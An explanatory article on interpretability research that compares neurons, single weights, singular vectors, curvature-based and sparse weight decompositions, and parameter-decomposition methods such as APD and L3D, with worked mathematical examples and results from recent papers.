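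He calls the audit preliminary and admits that the numbers depend on what counts as one job. Many neurons seem to do more than one job once weak activations count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The auditing tool can also make a neuron seem less specialized than it is. It classed some activations of a Titanic neuron as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

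Cammarata later returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons. He estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The model hasn't changed, so the rise from 1.7 per cent must come from better tools and a different standard, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, also warns against reading the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. That comparison also involves two different models.

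Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things close to what it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead mix unrelated features.

Much of his evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1, an early image model. One of its neurons became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects V shapes. When he first studied the model's last layer, he found almost no interpretable neurons there. He finds 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret after architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with model size and training data unchanged. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader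 concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated concepts.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to the IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

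The dispute about definitions matters for model editing. If "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, ablating the neuron removes both. A weight decomposition could in principle split the neuron's input row into a sum of two vectors, one for each pattern, which would make it possible to remove either one alone. So weight decomposition may be useful within a single neuron even if Cammarata is right about why the two patterns share it.

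### Tests of neurons in recent language models

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, removing the same share would leave about 240 active.

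This also supports weight decomposition, which depends on the assumption that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. The weak activations are a specific place to investigate Nanda's concern about completeness, because together they have a small effect that nobody has described.

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped these small circuits into clusters they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

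AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is fairly easy for a neuron with a narrow subject, and passages on neighbouring subjects would be harder to rule out. A more demanding test used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating it. The descriptions therefore missed about a quarter of the effect, even in the range where neurons are easiest to describe.

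Much of the older evidence of polysemanticity concerns the inputs that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

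They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to that fact. A neuron can therefore be easy to interpret and still be only part of a mechanism, which is a reason to look for components that span several neurons, as Braun and colleagues do.

Neurons are already useful for some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the latents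 of sparse autoencoders. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

After these results, the claim that neurons are unreadable is a weak argument for learned components. A better one is that attention's query, key, value and output matrices hold a large share of a transformer's weights but have no neurons, so explaining them requires a different kind of unit.

### Individual weights

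The smallest possible unit is a single entry in a weight matrix. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can identify the inputs on which one MLP weight matters. They used two weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces most weights to zero. One, from Gao and colleagues, was trained on Python code and has about 99 per cent of its weights at zero, while the other, from Drori, was trained on simple stories and has about 98 per cent at zero. They compared these with Drori's dense version of the story model, which has the same architecture, and with Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

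For each nonzero weight they ran the model with and without it and recorded the KL divergence at every position. They then showed the most affected passages to a language model, which proposed short Python functions to pick out such positions. One function might be true wherever the current token is a number between 200 and 202, for example. To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true, and separately everywhere except where $f$ is false:

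$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$ are the losses when the weight is kept only where $f$ is true and only where $f$ is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If $L_f$ is 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If $L_{\neg f}$ is 2.009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and $f$ is true at no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a function that is true everywhere would get a perfect score.

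| Model | Text used to write the description | Separate text | Ten further samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strict test requires a weight's average score over ten new text samples to be clearly and reliably high. The abstract's range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models lies between the rates for separate text and the strict rates. The strict rates are safer to use because they include far fewer lucky matches. They also separate sparse from dense models much more clearly.

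In the fairest comparison, between the two story models, the sparse model has about six times the rate of the dense one. Part of the gap probably reflects the size of each weight's effect. In the sparse models, removing a single weight changed the loss by at least 0.0001 for many weights, and roughly a quarter of those weights passed the strict test. The dense models had very few such weights. When thousands of weights contribute to the same computation, each has a tiny effect that is hard to measure, let alone describe. Even when a weight passes, its description covers only when it matters, which may not explain what it does. Single weights are therefore poor units for ordinary dense models and have to be grouped.

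### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) groups the weights of a matrix into rank-one pieces without any data or training:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Piece $i$ reads the direction $v_i$ and writes the direction $u_i$. All these vectors have length 1, the reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along $v_i$. The first $k$ pieces add up to the rank-$k$ matrix closest to the original, measured by squared error. When the singular values are all different, the decomposition is unique, except that the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ can be flipped together.

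Beren Millidge and Sid Black reported in 2022 that the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices were often interpretable. They multiplied the vectors by the matrix that relates the residual stream to the vocabulary, and for many vectors the highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group. This shows that singular vectors can point in meaningful directions, but not that the network uses each one as a separate mechanism.

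A 2026 method called NaNA provides some causal evidence. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it applies SVD to MLP weights and ranks the resulting components by how much they contribute to a chosen output token. A small set of top-ranked components can recover the prediction, but each component still connects to nearly every input and output coordinate.

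SVD requires perpendicular directions, which can prevent it from recovering a split even when the number of pieces is right. The earlier 2×2 matrix was split into piece A, which read (1, 1) and wrote (2, 1), and piece B, which read (1, −1) and wrote (1, −1). SVD cannot return this split because the two write directions are not perpendicular. Its pieces instead read approximately (0.88, 0.47) and (0.47, −0.88), with singular values of 3.26 and 1.84. For the input (2, 2), only A contributes in the earlier split, but both SVD pieces contribute.

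Superposition causes a more serious problem. Take a layer with two inputs and three ReLU neurons, whose weight rows have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \\ -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$$

Suppose the inputs are three features, one along each row of $W$, and only one is present at a time. The first feature is the input (1, 0), which gives $Wx = (1, -0.5, -0.5)$, and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0). Each of the other features also activates only its own neuron. The layer has three mechanisms, one per row, and for any one feature you can delete the other two rows without changing the output.

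SVD returns at most two pieces, since a 3×2 matrix has a rank of at most 2. It can't even settle which two, because

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both singular values equal the square root of 1.5, about 1.22, so the matrix stretches every input by the same factor and any two perpendicular reading directions give a valid SVD. The pair a computer program returns depends on the program and not on the network.

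If it returns the two coordinate axes, the pieces are the two columns of $W$. For the second feature, (−0.5, 0.87), the correct output is (0, 1, 0). With the first piece alone, the layer outputs (0, 0.25, 0.25), so the wrong neuron is as active as the right one. With the second piece alone, it outputs (0, 0.75, 0). The second and third features each need both pieces for an exact answer. No other pair of perpendicular directions would match all three features, because such a pair can line up with at most one of these rows.

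Lengthening the first row from 1 to 1.1 would remove the tie. The singular values would be about 1.31 and 1.22, and the reading directions would be uniquely determined as the coordinate axes. There would still be only two pieces for three mechanisms. To find all three, a decomposition must allow more pieces than the rank of the matrix, with directions that are not perpendicular. In this small example the neurons are the right pieces, but neurons cannot be used this way in attention or when a mechanism spans several of them.

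### Splitting weights by curvature

SVD also ignores how the model uses its weights. A piece with a large singular value may read a direction that hardly ever occurs in the activations, and a piece with a small one may read a direction that every prediction depends on. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire used the curvature of the loss instead. Near a minimum, a small change $d$ to the weights raises the loss by about

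$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

where $H$ contains the loss's second derivatives. High curvature means that even a small change in that direction does a lot of damage.

For an MLP matrix of 2,359,296 weights, $H$ would have over five trillion entries. A standard approximation called K-FAC replaces it with two much smaller matrices, one built from the activations that enter the layer and one from the gradients at its output. If $a_j$ and $g_i$ are the eigenvectors of these matrices, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, then

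$$W = \sum_{i,j} (g_i^\top W a_j)\, g_i a_j^\top$$

and the curvature along each rank-one piece is about $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues sorted the pieces by curvature and removed those at the low end. The edited language models recited much less memorised text. Arithmetic and the recall of facts also got worse, while logical reasoning held up well.

The pattern makes sense because curvature is averaged over many texts. If a direction in weight space matters only for one memorised passage, changing it barely affects the average loss, so its curvature is low. Many texts depend on the weights used for general reasoning, so their curvature is high. Curvature can therefore separate widely used weights from rarely used ones without labels for what the model has memorised, but it does not separate individual mechanisms. The reading directions $a_j$ are again perpendicular, and if the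 three features in the 3×2 example are equally common, those directions are as arbitrary as in SVD.

### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan and colleagues give up both perpendicular directions and an exact sum in order to get fewer connections. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), approximates a matrix as the product of two sparse ones. They treat activations as rows, so a layer computes $hW$, and

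$$W \approx AB, \qquad hAB = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (h \cdot A_{:,i})\, B_{i,:}$$

Unit $i$ reads column $i$ of $A$ and writes row $i$ of $B$. It is a rank-one piece like those above, but most entries in both vectors are zero, and each nonzero entry counts as one connection. In a 768×3,072 matrix, a rank-one piece with no zero entries has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 connections. If $A$ and $B$ together had half as many nonzero entries as $W$, 3,072 units would average 384 connections each.

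With so few entries, the product cannot match $W$ in every direction. SWD uses calibration data (a sample of the activations that the layer receives in ordinary use) to decide where accuracy matters. For a budget of $K$ nonzero entries, it looks for

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h \|hW - hAB\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Writing $E = W - AB$ for the error in the weights and $G = \mathbb{E}[h^\top h]$ for the average products of the activations, the quantity to minimise equals

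$$\text{tr}(E^\top G E)$$

Suppose the first input coordinate has a mean square of 100, the second has a mean square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. An error of 0.1 in a weight that reads the first coordinate then adds as much to the mean squared output error as an error of 1 in a weight that reads the second. Without calibration data, SWD sets $G$ to the identity matrix, so every direction counts equally. Because this variant needs only the weights, Yan and colleagues suggest it would allow analysis of each step of a training run. But it may use some of its capacity to fit directions that the model seldom uses.

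Finding the best sparse factors exactly is computationally intractable, so Yan and colleagues borrow an approximate solver called Double Sparse Factorization from research on model compression. It gives $A$ and $B$ fixed shares of the budget and improves one while holding the other still. Each improvement repeats three steps:

1. Solve a regularised least-squares problem, ignoring the limit on nonzero entries.
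2. Keep only as many entries as the budget allows and set the rest to zero.
3. Update a record of the difference between the two answers, which pulls the next least-squares solution towards the sparse one.

After a set number of rounds, the solver fixes the positions of the nonzero entries and all of $A$, then refits the remaining values in $B$. For a single matrix, this completes the method. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once. Errors could then build up from layer to layer, so they fine-tuned the nonzero values on next-token prediction while keeping the zeros in place. The sparse factors were still effective for finding circuits in the resulting model.

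### Circuit tests of sparse factors

Yan and colleagues used four standard tasks to find the units behind particular behaviours. In the greater-than task, the model should complete a range of years with a later year, and in another it should choose the right gendered pronoun. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, and took the top $k$ as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on new examples. To see whether it was sufficient, they set every other unit to its average activation. To see if it was necessary, they set the circuit's own units to their averages and left the rest alone.

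The experiments compared SWD with transcoders and with VPD, the weight-decomposition method from Bushnaq and colleagues, which learns rank-one components and a rule for which ones each input needs. They replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B. For a fair comparison, the language-model losses of any two replacements could differ by at most 0.001 before any units were removed. SWD reached that accuracy with less than 1 per cent of the data that the trained methods used. Its circuits typically met the same sufficiency and necessity targets with fewer connections and units.

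The saving in data is impressive, but the circuit comparison needs more care, particularly for VPD. VPD's original objective trains components to preserve the model's predictions. With that objective, it was not accurate enough in these single-matrix tests, so Yan and colleagues used only a modified version in the circuit comparison. This version reproduces the output of the replaced matrix rather than the whole model's, so its results are weak evidence about the original method.

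Counting connections also favours SWD, because SWD limits them directly and the other methods do not. Yan and colleagues partly address this with a control in which they factorised the original matrices exactly into dense factors. These factors did not match SWD's trade-off between circuit size and accuracy, so rewriting a matrix as a product is not enough without sparse connections.

A circuit with few connections can still be hard for a person to interpret. Suppose a unit in an MLP input matrix takes input from 20 coordinates of the residual stream and feeds 10 neurons. The neurons may well have meanings, but there is much less reason to expect the coordinates to have them, because the residual stream has no nonlinearity acting on each coordinate. Even if you knew every connection of the unit, you would still have to work out what that combination of coordinates represents. Yan and colleagues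 inspect some units and circuits by hand, but they mainly measure size and causal effect.

SWD also applies all its units to every input. It limits each unit's connections but not how many units are active on a given token, and the researcher chooses a circuit separately for each task. Because $AB$ only approximates $W$, the units leave out part of the original matrix, much as a dictionary leaves out part of an activation.

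### Models built with readable weights

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read in the first place. A bilinear MLP, which Pearce and colleagues analysed in 2024, is a gated MLP without the gate's nonlinearity:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\left((W_1 x) \odot (W_2 x)\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The amount written in any chosen output direction is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, so one can write it exactly as

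$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2$$

for a symmetric matrix $Q$ that depends only on the weights, with eigenvectors $q_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. For instance, a neuron that multiplies two inputs computes

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

which shows that the output rises with the sum of the inputs and falls with their difference, in either direction. Eigenvectors give this kind of explanation for the whole layer without running any text through it. The layer needs no more matrices than an ordinary gated MLP, so it adds little or nothing to the cost of training. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, however, and the exact formula does not apply to existing models with other nonlinearities.

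Gao and colleagues found that weight-sparse transformers have much smaller circuits than dense models with a similar pretraining loss, and that people can understand these circuits more easily. But according to Yan and colleagues, weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of comparable capability. Drori reduces the loss in capability by attaching a dense output layer to a sparse core. Even in weight-sparse models, only 10 to 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strict test.

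## Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity as criteria for components

Neurons, singular vectors and sparse factors each start from a chosen form for the pieces. In January 2025 Braun and colleagues started instead from the properties that the pieces should have, and left it to training to find pieces that have them. They listed three:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the weights of the original network.
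- Minimality: on any input from the training distribution, as few components as possible reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little machinery as possible, which in practice means low-rank matrices in few layers.

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) trains components, which are vectors in the space of all the network's weights, to meet these criteria.

### Degenerate solutions

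Without the simplicity criterion, the whole network can be a single component. This decomposition is faithful, because the component is identical to the original weights, and minimal, because every input needs exactly one component, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

Without the minimality criterion, each component could be a single weight, with zeros everywhere else. These components would sum exactly to the network's weights and be about as simple as possible, but a dense network would need an enormous number of them on every input.

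Without the faithfulness criterion, you could train a small expert network for each kind of task and use whichever suits the input. One simple component would then give the right output each time. But networks with different weights can behave identically, so the experts might work differently from the network they are meant to explain.

Requiring the right sum does not fully close this loophole. Braun and colleagues describe how to get around it: keep the unrelated experts $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$ and define one last component as whatever is missing,

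$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c$$

where $\theta^*$ is the vector of original weights. The total is now exact, and one expert per input is still enough. The leftover component is complicated, but no input uses it, and APD penalises complexity only in the components in use. So this absurd decomposition can satisfy all three criteria as stated.

Removing only half of the leftover exposes the problem, because what remains is neither the expert nor the original network, and its output will probably be wrong. Braun and colleagues therefore count components as inactive only if they can be removed wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. Checking every combination would take far too much compute, so APD relies on an estimate. Later methods test this condition more directly, as a fourth criterion called mechanistic faithfulness.

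Faithfulness may also limit feature splitting. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by one matrix of rank $d$, and typical inputs use all $d$ directions. A transcoder can keep lowering its loss by adding narrower latents. Braun and colleagues argue that APD would do best with a single component of rank $d$, because extra components would have to cancel out for the sum to equal the original matrix.

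### Minimum description length

Minimality and simplicity conflict, because merging two components reduces the number in use but makes the merged component more complex. Choosing between decompositions therefore requires a way to weigh the two criteria against each other. Braun and colleagues base theirs on the minimum description length principle, which says that the best account of some data takes the fewest bits to write down. They count the bits needed to record, for each input, which components the network used and how much each one mattered.

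Suppose there are $C$ rank-one components, and recording how much each one mattered takes $\alpha$ bits. Recording a number for every component then takes $C\alpha$ bits. If only a few are active, listing only those takes fewer bits, with $\log_2 C$ bits to identify each and $\alpha$ bits for its number. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per number, the full list takes 8,192 bits, and a list of five active components takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits.

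A component of higher rank is like several rank-one pieces that share a name. It needs one name and as many numbers as its total rank, so the description of an input $x$ has length

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})\right)$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in matrix $l$. The first term rewards minimality and the second simplicity. If the four-layer language model from the VPD paper were a single component, its 24 matrices would have a total rank of up to 18,432. At 8 bits each, every input would take about 147,000 bits to describe.

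The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should merge. On an input that uses both, merging saves one name, or $\log_2 C$ bits. On an input that uses only one, it wastes $\alpha$ bits on a number for the idle piece. Merging is therefore worthwhile if

$$n_{\text{both}} \log_2 C > n_{\text{one}}\, \alpha$$

where $n_{\text{both}}$ and $n_{\text{one}}$ are the numbers of inputs of each kind. With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 20$, inputs that use both pieces must be more than twice as common as inputs that use one. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges back into the original network, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit everything splits into rank-one pieces.

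The principle doesn't determine $\alpha$, so the researcher has to choose it. That choice sets how fine the decomposition is, much as the size of a dictionary affects how finely it splits features. The description also leaves out the information needed to specify the components themselves, so faithfulness has to be a separate requirement.

### The APD algorithm

Like L0, the number of active components and their ranks give gradient descent no slope to follow, so APD trains on smoother substitutes. It starts with a set of random components and repeats these steps:

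1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and compute the gradient of each output with respect to every weight.
2. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters on each input.
3. Select the components with the highest estimates.
4. Add up the selected components only, and run the network again with the sum as its weights.
5. Adjust the components to reduce a loss with one term for each criterion.

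The estimate in step 2 is called an attribution. For component $c$ and a network with $d$ outputs, it is

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{(g_1 \cdot P_c)^2 + \dots + (g_d \cdot P_c)^2}{d}}$$

where $g_o$ is the gradient of output $o$ with respect to all the weights. Each dot product predicts how much one output would change if one removed the component and the output were a linear function of the weights. The root mean square combines the outputs. Each output needs its own backward pass through the network. That is manageable for a toy network with 100 outputs, but a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary, 50,277 in the four-layer example. Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling might reduce this to one pass.

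In step 3, $k$ is an average over the batch. With $k = 1.28$ and 2,048 inputs, APD selects the 2,621 highest attributions in the whole batch, so one input may get three components and another none.

An APD component can therefore receive a strong input and still be inactive if nothing later in the network depends on its output. A transcoder latent, by contrast, is active when its input exceeds a threshold.

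The substitute for rank uses singular values. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values that are not zero, and APD penalises the sum of their $p$-th powers, with $p$ at 0.9 or 1 in the experiments. Compare two matrices whose squared entries add up to 1. One has a single singular value of 1, and the other has two of about 0.71. With $p = 0.9$ the first has a penalty of 1 and the second about 1.46, so at equal size the lower rank is cheaper. This sum is a power of what mathematicians call the Schatten norm. The full loss is

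$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x, \theta^*),\ f\big(x, \textstyle\sum_c s_c(x) P_c\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 for selected components and 0 for the rest, $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in matrix $l$. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between the terms. In some experiments Braun and colleagues added a term that compares hidden activations too, because the selected components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

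### Three toy networks

Testing whether APD recovers real mechanisms requires networks whose mechanisms are already known. The first test used the network from Elhage and colleagues that compresses five features into two dimensions. Each column of its matrix $W$ matters only when the corresponding feature is present. The correct decomposition therefore has five rank-one components, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere, whereas SVD could return at most two components.

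APD found all five. The average cosine similarity between a column and its component was 0.998, where 1 means an identical direction, and 0.996 in a larger version with 40 features and ten dimensions. But the components were too short, at 89 and 94 per cent of the right length. Since they still added up to $W$, the missing parts must have been in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component included a little of the others to reproduce the network's interference noise.

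The second network had more functions to compute than neurons. It took 100 inputs, each nonzero 1 per cent of the time, and had to return $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix wrote the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, one MLP with 50 neurons added its output, and the transpose of the random matrix read out the answers. The trained network spread each function over several shared neurons, which Braun and colleagues called compressed computation. Its error was lower than that of the obvious solution, which is to compute 50 of the ReLU functions and ignore the others.

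The researchers expected 100 components, one for each function, but trained 130 because some stop being selected during training and never recover. For each input, APD found a component that used the same neurons as the original network. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The error rose only a little when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but rose a lot when the removed half included those components. Some components also held part of a second function, and removing them raised the error more when that function was in use.

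The choice of $k$ affected how APD divided functions among components. On average, one of the 100 inputs was present at a time. With $k = 1.28$, APD had more components than it needed and spread some functions over several of them. With $k = 1$, more components held two complete functions.

The third network split the 50 neurons between two successive layers. APD learned components with weights in both layers. Most matched a single function, but more of them held two functions than in the one-layer case. When Braun and colleagues limited each component to rank one within each layer, no component could hold two complete functions, and the spreading at $k = 1.28$ almost disappeared.

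### Doubts about compressed computation

These tests depend on the known answers being right. A layer computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, by sharing neurons between functions that rarely occur together. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network might be doing something slightly different, so they called it compressed computation. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's low error to a side effect of the random matrix.

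The random directions in the residual stream are only nearly perpendicular, and typically overlap by about 0.03. If $W_E$ is the matrix that writes the inputs, the stream alone returns $W_E^\top W_E\, x$ instead of $x$, and the MLP has to make up the difference:

$$\text{target for the MLP} = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E$$

The matrix $M$ mixes a little of every input into every target. The network can lower its loss by fitting this mixture, even if it computes no more ReLU functions than it has neurons.

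Bhagat and colleagues trained the network with $M$ set to zero, and on sparse inputs it did no better than the obvious 50-function solution. A random $M$ restored the advantage, which grew with the size of $M$ up to a point. When they took a network trained with $M$ and continued training it on clean targets, its error immediately returned to that of the 50-function solution.

This means that the 100 separate functions were an assumption about what the network had learned, and the experiment does not show that APD can decompose computation in superposition. APD's components may still describe that network correctly. The two-layer network used the same kind of embedding, so it may have the same problem. The first toy network is unaffected, but it stores features in superposition without computing new functions of them.

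*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides a better test network. It removes the residual connection, which eliminates $M$, and replaces the squared error with the fourth power of the error. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half the functions and 0 on the rest, while another has an error of 0.71 on all of them. Both have a mean squared error of about 0.5, but their mean fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.25, so the new loss favours handling every function moderately well.

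With the ordinary squared error, the network learned only half of the functions. With the fourth power it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the 50-function solution's. Each input switched on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 such sets. To check that these sets identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input with a set of the same size. The strongest output was then always the one for the second input. They plan to test APD and its successor on this network.

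### Memory, tuning and attributions

Braun and colleagues consider APD suitable only for toy models. Each component can need as much memory as the network itself. The four-layer model's matrices contain 28 million weights, so 10,000 components could require storing 280 billion numbers. Low-rank components would need far less memory.

APD is also sensitive to its settings, especially the coefficients in the loss and, to a lesser extent, $k$. On the smallest superposition network, it worked only after Braun and colleagues adjusted how it computed attributions, and this adjustment did not help elsewhere. In another experiment, they built a network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions with separate neurons. Small changes in the settings led to very different results, and even the decomposition they picked to show has some weights in the wrong components. They had less trouble with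 larger toy models, so some of the sensitivity may come from the heavy interference in very small ones.

The attributions are a deeper problem, because a gradient only describes very small changes. The earlier attention head, for example, needs at least one of two components. With both present, the favoured position gets almost 100 per cent of the attention, and the gradient of its share with respect to the score is only about 0.000000002. Removing both components lowers the score by 20, so a linear estimate predicts that the share would change by 0.00000004. Because this estimate is so small, APD could leave both components out, even though removing them would actually halve the share.

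The simplicity penalty also depends on how a network arranges its computation. If one network computes a function in a single layer and another computes the same function across two, the second may have a higher total rank and so a higher penalty. This could discourage the cross-layer components that APD is supposed to find.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call APD impractical because it takes too much compute and is sensitive to hyperparameters. Their successor, SPD, uses rank-one subcomponents, learns to predict which ones an input needs, and avoids shrinking the components. VPD keeps the idea of sparsely used components that sum to the weights, and to encourage simplicity, Bushnaq and colleagues add a loss on how frequently components are used. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report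 that decomposing large models still takes vast amounts of compute.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions in weight space without requiring them to add up to the weights. Their method, L3D, pairs each input with another chosen at random and measures the difference $D$ between the network's two outputs. It then computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights, with the second output held fixed. This gradient shows which small changes to the weights would move the first output towards the second or away from it. L3D learns two matrices that compress such gradients and rebuild them:

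$$\nabla_W D \approx V_{\text{out}}\, \Lambda\, V_{\text{in}}\, \nabla_W D$$

In L3D, $V_{\text{in}}$ computes a strength for each learned direction, $\Lambda$ keeps the strongest 10 per cent across a batch and sets the rest to zero, and the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the directions. This is close to a TopK sparse autoencoder trained on gradients instead of activations. Because the directions also have low rank, L3D keeps versions of both minimality and simplicity, but it drops faithfulness.

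As a result, the directions have no natural size or sign, and subtracting one from the weights does not remove a definite part of the network. Chrisman and colleagues test a direction by moving the weights a chosen distance along it and checking which outputs change.

L3D was tested on four toy networks. In one with five features in two dimensions, it found the five expected directions but missed 19 per cent of the gradient. In another with ten inputs and five hidden units, each output was a weighted sum of the inputs, so different mechanisms shared the same weights. L3D had an error of 6.4 per cent on this network, and its directions closely matched the true coefficients ($r^2$ of 0.92). In a third network, groups of five inputs were always present or absent together, and L3D found directions for whole groups.

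The hardest case was a network with four hidden layers that squared each of five inputs. L3D found one direction for each input, and moving the weights along it mainly changed the matching output, but the error was 32 per cent. Part of this error came from the 10 per cent limit, which allowed an average of only half a direction per sample.

Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, using 100 directions. Many had a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank" or "a" after "Once upon". This is encouraging because attention is hard for dictionaries. However, the error was 40 per cent, and they judged the roles by reading the most affected texts. In a block of an image model, the error was 23 per cent, but the directions seemed harder to interpret and 40 per cent were never used.

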